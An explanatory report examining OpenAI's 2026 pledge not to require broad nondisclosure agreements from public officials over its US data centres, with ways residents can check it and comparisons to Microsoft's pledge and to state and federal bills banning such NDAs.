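OpenAI has described its local compacts for Georgia and Ohio only as documents still to be written. In July it invited Effingham County residents to an open house. Their comments would help shape a "Georgia Community Compact" that would set priorities, commitments and accountability measures, according to WABE's *$20 billion OpenAI data center to open in Effingham County*. OpenAI called the promises it had already made there "initial commitments". In August it wrote that the Ohio Compact would contain "specific, public measures".

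The word "compact" doesn't settle whether either document will be legally binding. If OpenAI just publishes one on its website, it will have the same legal status as the national Compact. If the county also signs it and each side takes on obligations, it could be a contract. In its August post, OpenAI didn't specify who would sign the Ohio Compact or what would happen if the company broke it. It also called SB Energy's $40 million for Pike County both a "commitment" and a "community agreement", which could differ legally.

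In Ohio, SB Energy would have to sign the compact as well before anyone could hold the site's owner to a promise about NDAs.

OpenAI's annual report on Ohio will cover local hiring, community investment, and water and energy use. OpenAI could easily add a list of every confidentiality agreement it has with a public body, with the date, parties and subject of each. The list wouldn't reveal trade secrets, and it would let residents check the promise without guessing which office to ask.

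A local compact can't protect residents during the first months of talks, because OpenAI needs a site, and usually some agreement with local officials, before it can write one. Until then, residents have only the national promise.

### How a resident could test it

A resident or reporter can start by sending a public-records request to every public body that might have dealt with the company: the county, the development authority, the city, the water supplier and the state commerce department. The request should ask for all confidentiality agreements about the project, including confidentiality clauses in other contracts, such as an option to buy land.

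A search for "OpenAI" in Effingham records could miss an agreement with its affiliate, Octans GA LLC, or a file labelled "Project Gateway", the name on the authority's agenda. OpenAI calls the site Project Camellia. A records request should include all these names, as well as the developer, any broker and any firm that markets public land.

A request for the agreements should also cover the emails that accompanied them, which can show whether OpenAI required an NDA or an official volunteered it. An email in which a company representative refuses to meet until an official signs would prove a breach even under the Compact's weaker wording.

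The agency may refuse a records request at first. Georgia, for instance, lets its state economic development department withhold a project's records until the company has made a binding commitment. The same request is worth sending again after the deal is signed, when that reason for refusing no longer applies.

The next step is to put the dates in order. For Effingham they look like this:

| Date | What happened |
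|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | OpenAI first met the development authority |
| 13 July 2026 | OpenAI released the authority's director from his NDA |
| 21 July 2026 | The authority approved the tax break |
| 22 July 2026 | The authority announced the project |

The announcement came 265 days after the first meeting. The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority's *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment* (2026) named the company and the industrial park, but residents had already lost their chance to comment before the tax vote.

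The dates also show why checking when an NDA ended isn't enough. The director's NDA ended before the vote, which would look fairly good in a compliance report, but it made no difference to residents. A good test should count the days between the first public notice naming the company and the first vote that commits the county to anything.

The last step is to compare what officials withheld with the strict reading of the exception. If the county withholds a water-use forecast as "competitively sensitive", someone should be able to explain what a competitor would learn from it.

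The possible results are not all equally serious:

| What the search finds | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| After 5 November 2026, OpenAI requires an NDA that hides its name and the whole project through a public vote | Yes, under both versions of the promise |
| An official volunteers a broad NDA and OpenAI signs it | Yes under "will not use"; probably not under "will not require" |
| OpenAI requires a term covering "all competitively sensitive information" | Yes if "narrow" means anything, though OpenAI could dispute it |
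| OpenAI requires a term covering only security drawings and an unreleased cooling design | No |
| OpenAI threatens an official with a broad NDA from before the promise | Yes under "will not use"; arguable under "will not require" |
| SB Energy requires a broad NDA in Pike County | No, because the promise doesn't cover the site |

These answers assume OpenAI will own and operate the site, except in Pike County. Effingham's NDA would fail the test if OpenAI required it today, but it isn't a breach because OpenAI ended it before making the promise.

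A search that finds no secrecy agreement doesn't rule one out, because an official might have signed on a phone and kept no copy, or made only a spoken promise to say nothing. A resident can also ask each commissioner at a public meeting whether he has signed anything about a data centre, and a refusal to answer would at least be a reason to keep asking.

### Closed meetings

Officials can keep a project secret without signing anything by discussing it in a closed session. Every state has an open-meetings law that lets public bodies meet in private for certain purposes, commonly to discuss buying land or get legal advice. In Ohio, a council may also close a meeting to consider the trade secrets or business strategy of a company that wants economic development help. All the members present must first agree, in a recorded vote, that privacy is necessary.

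Under that rule, the minutes will show that the council went into closed session and why, even if they don't name the company. A resident who sees "economic development" on several agendas in a row can ask questions. Private briefings leave less evidence. If a company meets council members one or two at a time, there may be no quorum (the minimum number for an official meeting), and so no public notice or minutes.

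A lawsuit can also move talks out of public view. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for Related Digital's data centre. The developer and the landowners sued, and the township settled that autumn on terms that let the project go ahead. Michigan law lets a public body discuss settlement strategy with its lawyer in private. A township can't bargain well if the other side hears its lawyer's advice, but the rule also meant that residents who had just won a public vote had no right to follow the discussion that could undo it.

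Sometimes officials have no details to disclose because the planning hasn't been done yet. Georgia requires a regional review of very large developments, which begins with a form from the local government. The form for the Effingham County data centre gave little detail, while forms for data centres in Troup and Clayton counties the same week included expected tax revenue, daily water demand and traffic, according to The Current's *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026). The explanation in Effingham was that detailed planning couldn't start until there was an agreement.

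That may be true, but it means the authority approved 15 years of tax breaks before the public had those figures. A ban on NDAs can't force a company to produce a water forecast early, but a county can do so by refusing to vote without one.

### DTE's blacked-out contracts

Electricity contracts are the hardest documents for residents to see, and the best-known case is in Saline Township. On 31 October 2025 DTE, the local utility, asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two contracts for the data centre: one to supply 1.4 gigawatts of power for 19 years and one for battery storage for 15 years. DTE's nominal customer was Green Chile Ventures, a company connected to Related Digital.

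DTE filed public copies of the contracts with large parts blacked out. It also asked the commission to approve them without a contested case, a court-like procedure in which outside parties can demand documents and question witnesses. Michigan law allows approval without a contested case if a deal won't raise costs for other customers.

People disagreed about whether the deal would raise residents' costs. Dana Nessel, Michigan's attorney general, asked for a contested case and argued that the public couldn't check DTE's assurances against contracts with so much missing. OpenAI later wrote that the structure was "designed to help ensure" that the project wouldn't affect existing customers' rates or supply. OpenAI may be right, but residents needed the full terms to judge.

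The commission approved the contracts unanimously on 18 December 2025, without a contested case. It attached conditions, including one meant to make DTE, rather than its other customers, responsible for costs that the data centre didn't cover. The commissioners and their staff could read the full contracts, so the deal got an independent review. But the public couldn't see all the terms and had to trust the commission's reading of the rest.

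OpenAI's promise doesn't cover this site or private utilities, and it wouldn't have changed any of this. DTE used the commission's procedure for confidential filings, which doesn't require a secrecy agreement with any official. Even a contested case might have involved secrecy agreements, because outside parties often have to sign one before reading confidential material. If the attorney general's staff had signed one, they could have challenged the contract but couldn't have told the public what was in it.

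In Georgia, OpenAI is better placed to avoid a repeat because it is dealing directly with the utility. Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI won approval in August, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Georgia Power, OpenAI contract approved for Effingham center*. Utilities often redact contracts partly to protect the customer's information. OpenAI could tell Georgia Power that it doesn't object to publishing the minimum payments, exit fees and financial guarantees. These terms protect other customers if OpenAI uses less power than it ordered, and they have little to do with how its computers work.

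### Since 5 November

By early December 2026, there was no widely reported case of anyone invoking the promise or catching OpenAI breaking it. This is very weak evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise, because if officials kept quiet for 14 months, as they did in Beaver Dam, an agreement signed the day after OpenAI's announcement would stay hidden until January 2028.

The promise can be checked sooner in Effingham, where OpenAI is still dealing with the county. A resident could ask the county now for every confidentiality term that OpenAI or Octans has proposed to it since 5 November. If the terms cover only a short list of security drawings, OpenAI is keeping the promise as it described it. If a contract stops county staff from discussing the campus's water or power, OpenAI will have to explain how that counts as narrow.

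## How other companies' pledges and the law compare

In March 2026, about eight months before OpenAI's pledge, Microsoft promised to stop using NDAs with local governments. Microsoft's promise is stronger in most respects. Its *Putting communities first* says the company decided "to end the use of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with local governments". Bisnow called this a first among major tech firms and reported that it surprised many in the industry.

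### Microsoft's promise

Microsoft's promise applies worldwide, while OpenAI's applies only in the United States. Microsoft's also has no ownership condition. It refers to communities where Microsoft operates or wants to operate data centres, so it should cover sites Microsoft runs in rented buildings. At the data centres Microsoft builds for OpenAI, Microsoft's promise should protect local officials from NDAs even where OpenAI's doesn't.

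OpenAI hasn't offered to release anyone from old agreements, whereas Microsoft said it was trying to identify every active NDA it has with a local government anywhere and would contact those governments to end them. If its 2024 agreement with Kenosha, Wisconsin, was still in force, the city should have heard from the company. But Microsoft set no deadline and didn't promise to publish a list, so outsiders can't easily tell how many NDAs are left. It will also decide case by case what to do about records from the period when an NDA applied.

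Microsoft's wording is narrower in one respect, because it covers "local governments" while OpenAI's covers "public officials", which should include state officials. Microsoft could still ask for a broad NDA from a state commerce department, or from a state university selling land, as the University of Minnesota did in Rosemount, without breaking its pledge.

Microsoft's exception looks a lot like OpenAI's. In "certain limited circumstances", Microsoft may share trade secrets or competitively sensitive information with a local government and try to keep it out of public records where the law allows. But Microsoft's example is the detailed design and security specifications that a building permit may require, which makes it harder to stretch the exception to cover a tax break. Microsoft also wrote about protecting information "from records disclosure", which suggests it will ask officials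 to claim an exemption in a public-records law rather than sign anything. Google relied on such an exemption in The Dalles, so residents could still face a long fight to find out how much water a data centre uses.

Microsoft also warned that it may not have all the details early, because it buys land first and designs the buildings later. That is reasonable, but a council may have to vote on the land before anyone knows how much water the buildings will need.

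Like OpenAI, Microsoft has described its promise in both stronger and weaker terms. According to GeekWire, Rima Alaily, who leads Microsoft's infrastructure legal team, wrote on LinkedIn that NDAs would no longer be the "default mechanism". That wording still allows Microsoft to use them whenever it chooses. Alaily added that the company would continue using NDAs when it buys land privately, so it could still ask a farming family to keep quiet.

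There is little evidence yet of how Microsoft's promise has worked. In June 2026 the company repeated it to state lawmakers in Ohio and said it wouldn't ask for property tax abatements on new projects there, according to Hoodline's *Microsoft Ditches Secret Ohio Data Center Deals, Leaves Big Tech Squirming* (2026), an article written with the help of AI. Activists and some lawmakers welcomed this but pointed out that it wouldn't undo past deals or stop Microsoft's rivals from making similar ones. Wisconsin Watch (2026) noted that the local governments that had signed the NDAs got less attention than Microsoft did; a council used to secrecy can continue it without a contract.

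Explaining Microsoft's change of mind, a representative named Noble told a Wisconsin audience that NDAs "were working counter" to the company's partnership with communities, WisPolitics reported. He also said that Microsoft and other tech firms were finding it less necessary to protect proprietary information as data centres became more widespread. Months later, OpenAI still listed "proprietary" information as a separate category in its exception. If Microsoft can mostly do without that protection, OpenAI should be able to explain why it still needs it.

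Microsoft has been less keen on laws about openness. GeekWire called it a key player in defeating a bill in Washington, its home state, where it has roughly 30 data centres. The bill would have required data centres to disclose more, but it would also have restricted their environmental effects, so Microsoft may have objected mainly to the restrictions. Without such a law, residents there have a promise that Microsoft can withdraw and that doesn't cover its competitors.

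### Google, Amazon, Meta and the rest

No large company besides OpenAI and Microsoft is known to have made such a promise. Before OpenAI's announcement, the data centre research firm DC Byte wrote in *What Microsoft’s Community-First AI Infrastructure Plan Means* that Microsoft was the only hyperscaler (a company that runs one of the largest cloud-computing networks) to have stopped requiring NDAs from local governments. It also wrote that Amazon had signed a White House pledge to pay its full energy costs, and that Meta and Oracle had made similar commitments on costs, water and jobs. None of those commitments would let officials name the company behind a proposed data centre.

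Google has come closest to OpenAI's pledge, because it stopped treating water use at individual sites as a trade secret after the dispute in The Dalles. Meta still defended its use of NDAs in comments to Type Investigations in 2026. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is known to have made a promise about NDAs.

Of the other companies' positions, Oracle's matters most to people living near OpenAI's data centres. At sites Oracle runs for OpenAI, such as Saline Township, officials depend on Oracle to make its own pledge against broad secrecy agreements or on the state to pass a law against them.

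### The ban Delaware's legislature passed

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have proposed banning these agreements, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). By 21 August 2026, only Delaware's legislature had passed such a bill. The proposals came from lawmakers in both parties, but business groups opposed them.

Delaware's House approved Senate Bill 312 by 37 votes to 3 on 24 June. LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026) lists the bill as enrolled, meaning both houses have passed it and it can go to the governor, Matt Meyer. It is law only if he has signed it.

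The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that would keep the public from information about a large data centre, planned or built. It defines "large" as using, or being "capable of using", at least 100 megawatts, so a company can't escape the ban by starting small in a building designed for more. All of OpenAI's announced campuses are far above that threshold.

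WBOC reported that a forbidden agreement would be "void and unenforceable". An official who had signed one could talk about the project, and a company that sued him for it should lose. The official summary lists no fine for signing and no exception for trade secrets. Delaware's public-records law has its own exemption for trade secrets, so an agency could still refuse to hand over a cooling design. The ban would leave officials free to answer questions, but it wouldn't require them to answer or require anyone to publish anything.

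It may also not cover the people who often handle the first talks. A nonprofit called the Delaware Prosperity Partnership does much of the state's business recruitment, and it isn't obviously a state agency, county or municipality. Wisconsin's courts treated a similar body in Beaver Dam as public, but Delaware's might not.

### The bill North Dakota rejected

North Dakota considered a much tougher bill in a special session in September 2026. The Legislative Assembly's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill No. 2406* (2026) shows how thorough such a law can be and how an exception can weaken it.

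The amended text would have bound the state, its local governments, their employees and officials, and any "person or contractor acting on behalf of" them. That would have included a firm like Broe, which markets public land in Effingham County. The text would have banned NDAs, whether separate contracts or single clauses, that had the effect of hiding information about a project's location, energy demand, water use or other effects on the community. It would also have banned terms that make an official get the developer's permission before speaking, like the one Governor Landry's press secretary signed with Meta. It covered all industrial projects as well as data centres.

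Each developer would have to declare, under penalty of perjury, that it had no forbidden NDA. If it had one, no agency could approve its permits, zoning or tax incentives. An agency that signed one would face a civil penalty of at most $1,000, which is very little next to the cost of a multibillion-dollar data centre.

The amendment also let agencies sign NDAs about any information that state law already makes confidential or exempt. This is a better test than OpenAI's, because a legislature and courts define the exemptions, and a company can't add to them by calling something "competitively sensitive". But North Dakota's records law exempts the identity and location of a business that hasn't yet made its interest in the state public. Agencies could therefore have kept hiding the company's name during early talks, when secrecy helps a developer most. That exemption doesn't generally cover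 permit applications, so the secrecy would probably have ended once the developer applied for a permit.

The Senate rejected the bill 32 to 15, according to News From The States' *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote* (2026). Governor Kelly Armstrong had testified that the state's transparency laws were sufficient, though he was open to debating their enforcement.

Armstrong and others also thought it made no sense to punish a company because an official had signed an illegal NDA. Terry Effertz, who runs the technology association TechND, warned that the bill could stop a project "over a paperwork violation" (News From The States' *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (2026)). Austin Foss, a Democratic representative, replied that existing penalties were "a slap on the wrist" and that both parties to an NDA should be held responsible,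 according to News From The States' *Data center nondisclosure bill lacks support in committee* (2026).

Foss is right that both should be held accountable, since the company usually asks for the NDA and often writes it. But Effertz had a point about the remedy, because the amended text didn't let a developer fix the problem by publishing the agreement and restarting the hearings. One bad clause could have permanently blocked a project that residents wanted, when a new hearing would have served them better.

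### Other states

Other bills stalled at various stages:

| State | What happened | What the bill would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | The House passed it; it went to the Senate | Banned NDAs between data centre developers and municipalities |
| Oklahoma | The House backed it in March 2026, but it hadn't cleared the legislature by late August | Banned data centre NDAs |
| Minnesota | A House committee approved it in March 2026; it didn't pass | Limited NDAs that bind local officials, staff and consultants |
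| Utah | It died in a Senate committee | Made governments publish any forbidden NDA, and let residents sue |

Pennsylvania's bill got 171 votes in the House, with support from both parties, according to KYW Newsradio's *Pa. bill would prohibit NDAs between data center developers and municipalities*. BillTrack50's *Data Center Transparency Act* (2026) probably describes the same bill. That bill sets the threshold at 10 megawatts, a tenth of Delaware's, and has the attorney general enforce the ban. Pennsylvania's legislative session ended on 30 November, so any bill that hadn't passed by then has to start again.

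Oklahoma's debate followed a scandal in Coweta, where the developer of Tucson's Project Blue had proposed another data centre. The city manager, Julie Casteen, said the request had only just arrived, but later admitted she had known about it since the city signed an NDA in May 2024, according to OK Energy Today's *State House supports bill to stop data center non-disclosure agreements* (2026). When city council members learned of the project a year later, they were asked to sign NDAs too.

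The League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* described a bipartisan Minnesota bill that covered consultants as well as staff and elected officials. The Minnesota Chamber of Commerce's *Key issues* (2026) says the Chamber's "wins" for the year included defeating one proposal to ban NDAs for data centres and another to ban them for all economic development.

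The Republican legislator Peggy Scott voted against a Minnesota ban because residents can already use the state's records law to ask whether an official has signed an NDA. She encouraged citizens "to be more diligent", according to Civic Media's *After setback in the House, ban on Minnesota NDAs has narrow path* (2026). Her argument is the most common one against a ban, but it is weak. In Rosemount, Minnesota, a resident would have had to ask about "Jimnist LLC" without knowing that Meta was behind it. Even if a resident finds an NDA, the official who signed it still can't discuss the project.

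Utah's bill had the most practical remedy. A government that signed a forbidden NDA would have had to post it online within 30 days and keep it there for at least five years, according to the Better Utah Institute. Residents could have asked a court to void the agreement or order its publication without relying on the attorney general, who might not want to sue a fellow official.

Two states have enacted data centre laws that differ from OpenAI's pledge. Florida's, signed in May 2026, orders a study of data centres by July 2027 and requires utility regulators to keep data centres' costs off other customers, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). It doesn't ban NDAs with state agencies. Nebraska's LB 1010 requires disclosure and a community benefits agreement. The campaign group Bold Nebraska believes it is the first state law to require such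 an agreement. This could make a developer deal openly with residents at some point, but that isn't the same as freeing officials to speak from the start.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced several bills on secrecy, but none had become law by early December 2026. All of them will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

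The No Harm Data Centers Act has the most direct bearing on local deals. Its sponsor, the Ohio Democrat Greg Landsman, wants tech companies "to negotiate their deals in public", according to his office's *Landsman Leads New Bill Requiring Big Tech to Pay for Data Centers*. Under the bill, courts could no longer enforce an NDA against an elected official in a dispute about building a data centre, according to PolicyRisk's *No Harm Data Centers Act*. This is less direct than the prohibition on NDAs with elected officials that Landsman's office describes. Congress also made some NDAs unenforceable in sexual harassment cases through the Speak Out Act of 2022.

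A company could still ask an official to sign an NDA, and an official who hadn't heard of the law might stay quiet. But the bill would cover old NDAs, because it would apply to any claim filed after it became law. Its main weakness is that it would protect only people who held elected office when they agreed to the NDA. It would not protect Brandt Herndon, who ran the talks for Effingham County's development authority, or Barbra Coffee, who signed for Tucson, because both were staff.

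Michigan Republican Tom Barrett's *No Data Center NDAs Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would stop members of Congress from signing NDAs to get information about a planned data centre. It would have applied to the NDA that Julia Letlow of Louisiana signed with Meta's subsidiary, but it would not cover one signed by a county commissioner. FastDemocracy's *HR 10118* (2026) shows that the bill went to a House committee on 20 August and lists no later vote.

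The *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill from the New Jersey Democrat LaMonica McIver, would make developers of AI data centres disclose certain information before they build. A ban on NDAs doesn't require this disclosure, so officials who are free to talk may still know very little. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a resolution that criticises NDAs for hiding who owns a data centre until it is too late to object. Common Dreams reported that it would give communities a right to reject a project through an open process, but the resolution isn't binding.

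### OpenAI's proposal and a complete ban

In its Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, OpenAI asks states to set narrow limits on when developers can require officials to sign NDAs, and to make the terms of tax incentives public. Unlike OpenAI's own promise, a state law along these lines would apply to SB Energy in Ohio and Oracle in Michigan.

The word "require" leaves the same gap here as in OpenAI's Compact, because officials could still sign voluntarily. A law should ban the agreement no matter who suggests it.

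Some campaigners want to go much further. Food & Water Watch's *So-Called AI Data Center “Ratepayer Protection Act” is Egregious Handout* (2026) calls for a complete halt to new data centre construction, which would make most questions about NDAs irrelevant while it lasted. Other groups want to ban the agreements themselves. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* calls on Congress to forbid data centre developers from signing NDAs with state and local governments in large economic development projects. The American Economic Liberties Project has sent state legislators a brief asking for bans, according to Pluribus News' *Consumer advocate urges states to ban NDAs in data center deals*.

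The best argument for a complete ban is that it is easy to understand. A junior county employee wouldn't have to work out whether a water forecast is competitively sensitive, and a resident who found a signed NDA would know that somebody had broken the law. Under OpenAI's approach, the resident might need a lawyer to tell whether the NDA was allowed.

OpenAI's approach handles real secrets better than a complete ban, under which a company could lose trade-secret protection for an unreleased design by showing it to an inspector. North Dakota's text dealt with this by allowing NDAs only for information that the law already protects. A state could copy that rule and also prohibit anyone from hiding the company's name, the site, the expected power and water use or the public subsidy once a vote is approaching.

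Requiring tax terms to be published is a useful addition to AI Now's ban, because officials who are allowed to discuss a tax break can still choose not to. But the publication date matters. In Effingham County, the authority approved a 15-year tax break the day before it announced the project. A law that let it publish the terms a week later would have satisfied OpenAI's request, but the public would have seen them too late to influence the decision.

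People who oppose state bans often worry that companies will take their projects to another state. FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers* notes that companies use NDAs partly to keep their offers competitive, and a developer comparing five states might drop the one where officials can talk. No state has had a ban long enough to test this, but the evidence so far suggests the risk is smaller than officials fear. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana got a $10 billion data centre without NDAs, and companies also have to build where they can find enough land and electricity. Microsoft has said it will build without NDAs with local governments everywhere, so a ban on those shouldn't drive it away, and it shouldn't drive OpenAI away either if OpenAI means what it promised.

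A federal ban would answer the objection, since a company couldn't escape it by moving to another state. It would need careful wording, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't order state governments to carry out federal policy. But Congress can regulate private companies, and AI Now's proposal is aimed at the developers. Getting a federal ban passed would be harder, because Delaware's is the only legislature known to have passed even a state ban.

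The table uses Delaware's bill as the closest thing to an enacted law, and AI Now's proposal as the complete ban:

| | OpenAI's pledge | Microsoft's pledge | Delaware's SB 312 | AI Now's proposed federal ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Public officials, at future US sites that OpenAI owns and operates | Local governments worldwide | State agencies, counties and municipalities; data centres of 100 megawatts or more | Data centre developers dealing with state and local governments on large projects |
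| Exceptions | Security information, trade secrets, and proprietary or competitively sensitive information | Trade secrets and competitively sensitive information; NDAs for private land purchases continue | None in the official summary; exemptions in the records law still apply | None proposed |
| Timing | From 5 November 2026; doesn't cancel older NDAs | From March 2026; Microsoft is also ending older NDAs | Passed in June 2026; takes effect only if signed into law | From first contact, if Congress passes it |
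| Enforcement | No penalty; mainly public pressure | No penalty; mainly public pressure | NDAs are void, so a company can't enforce them | For Congress to decide |
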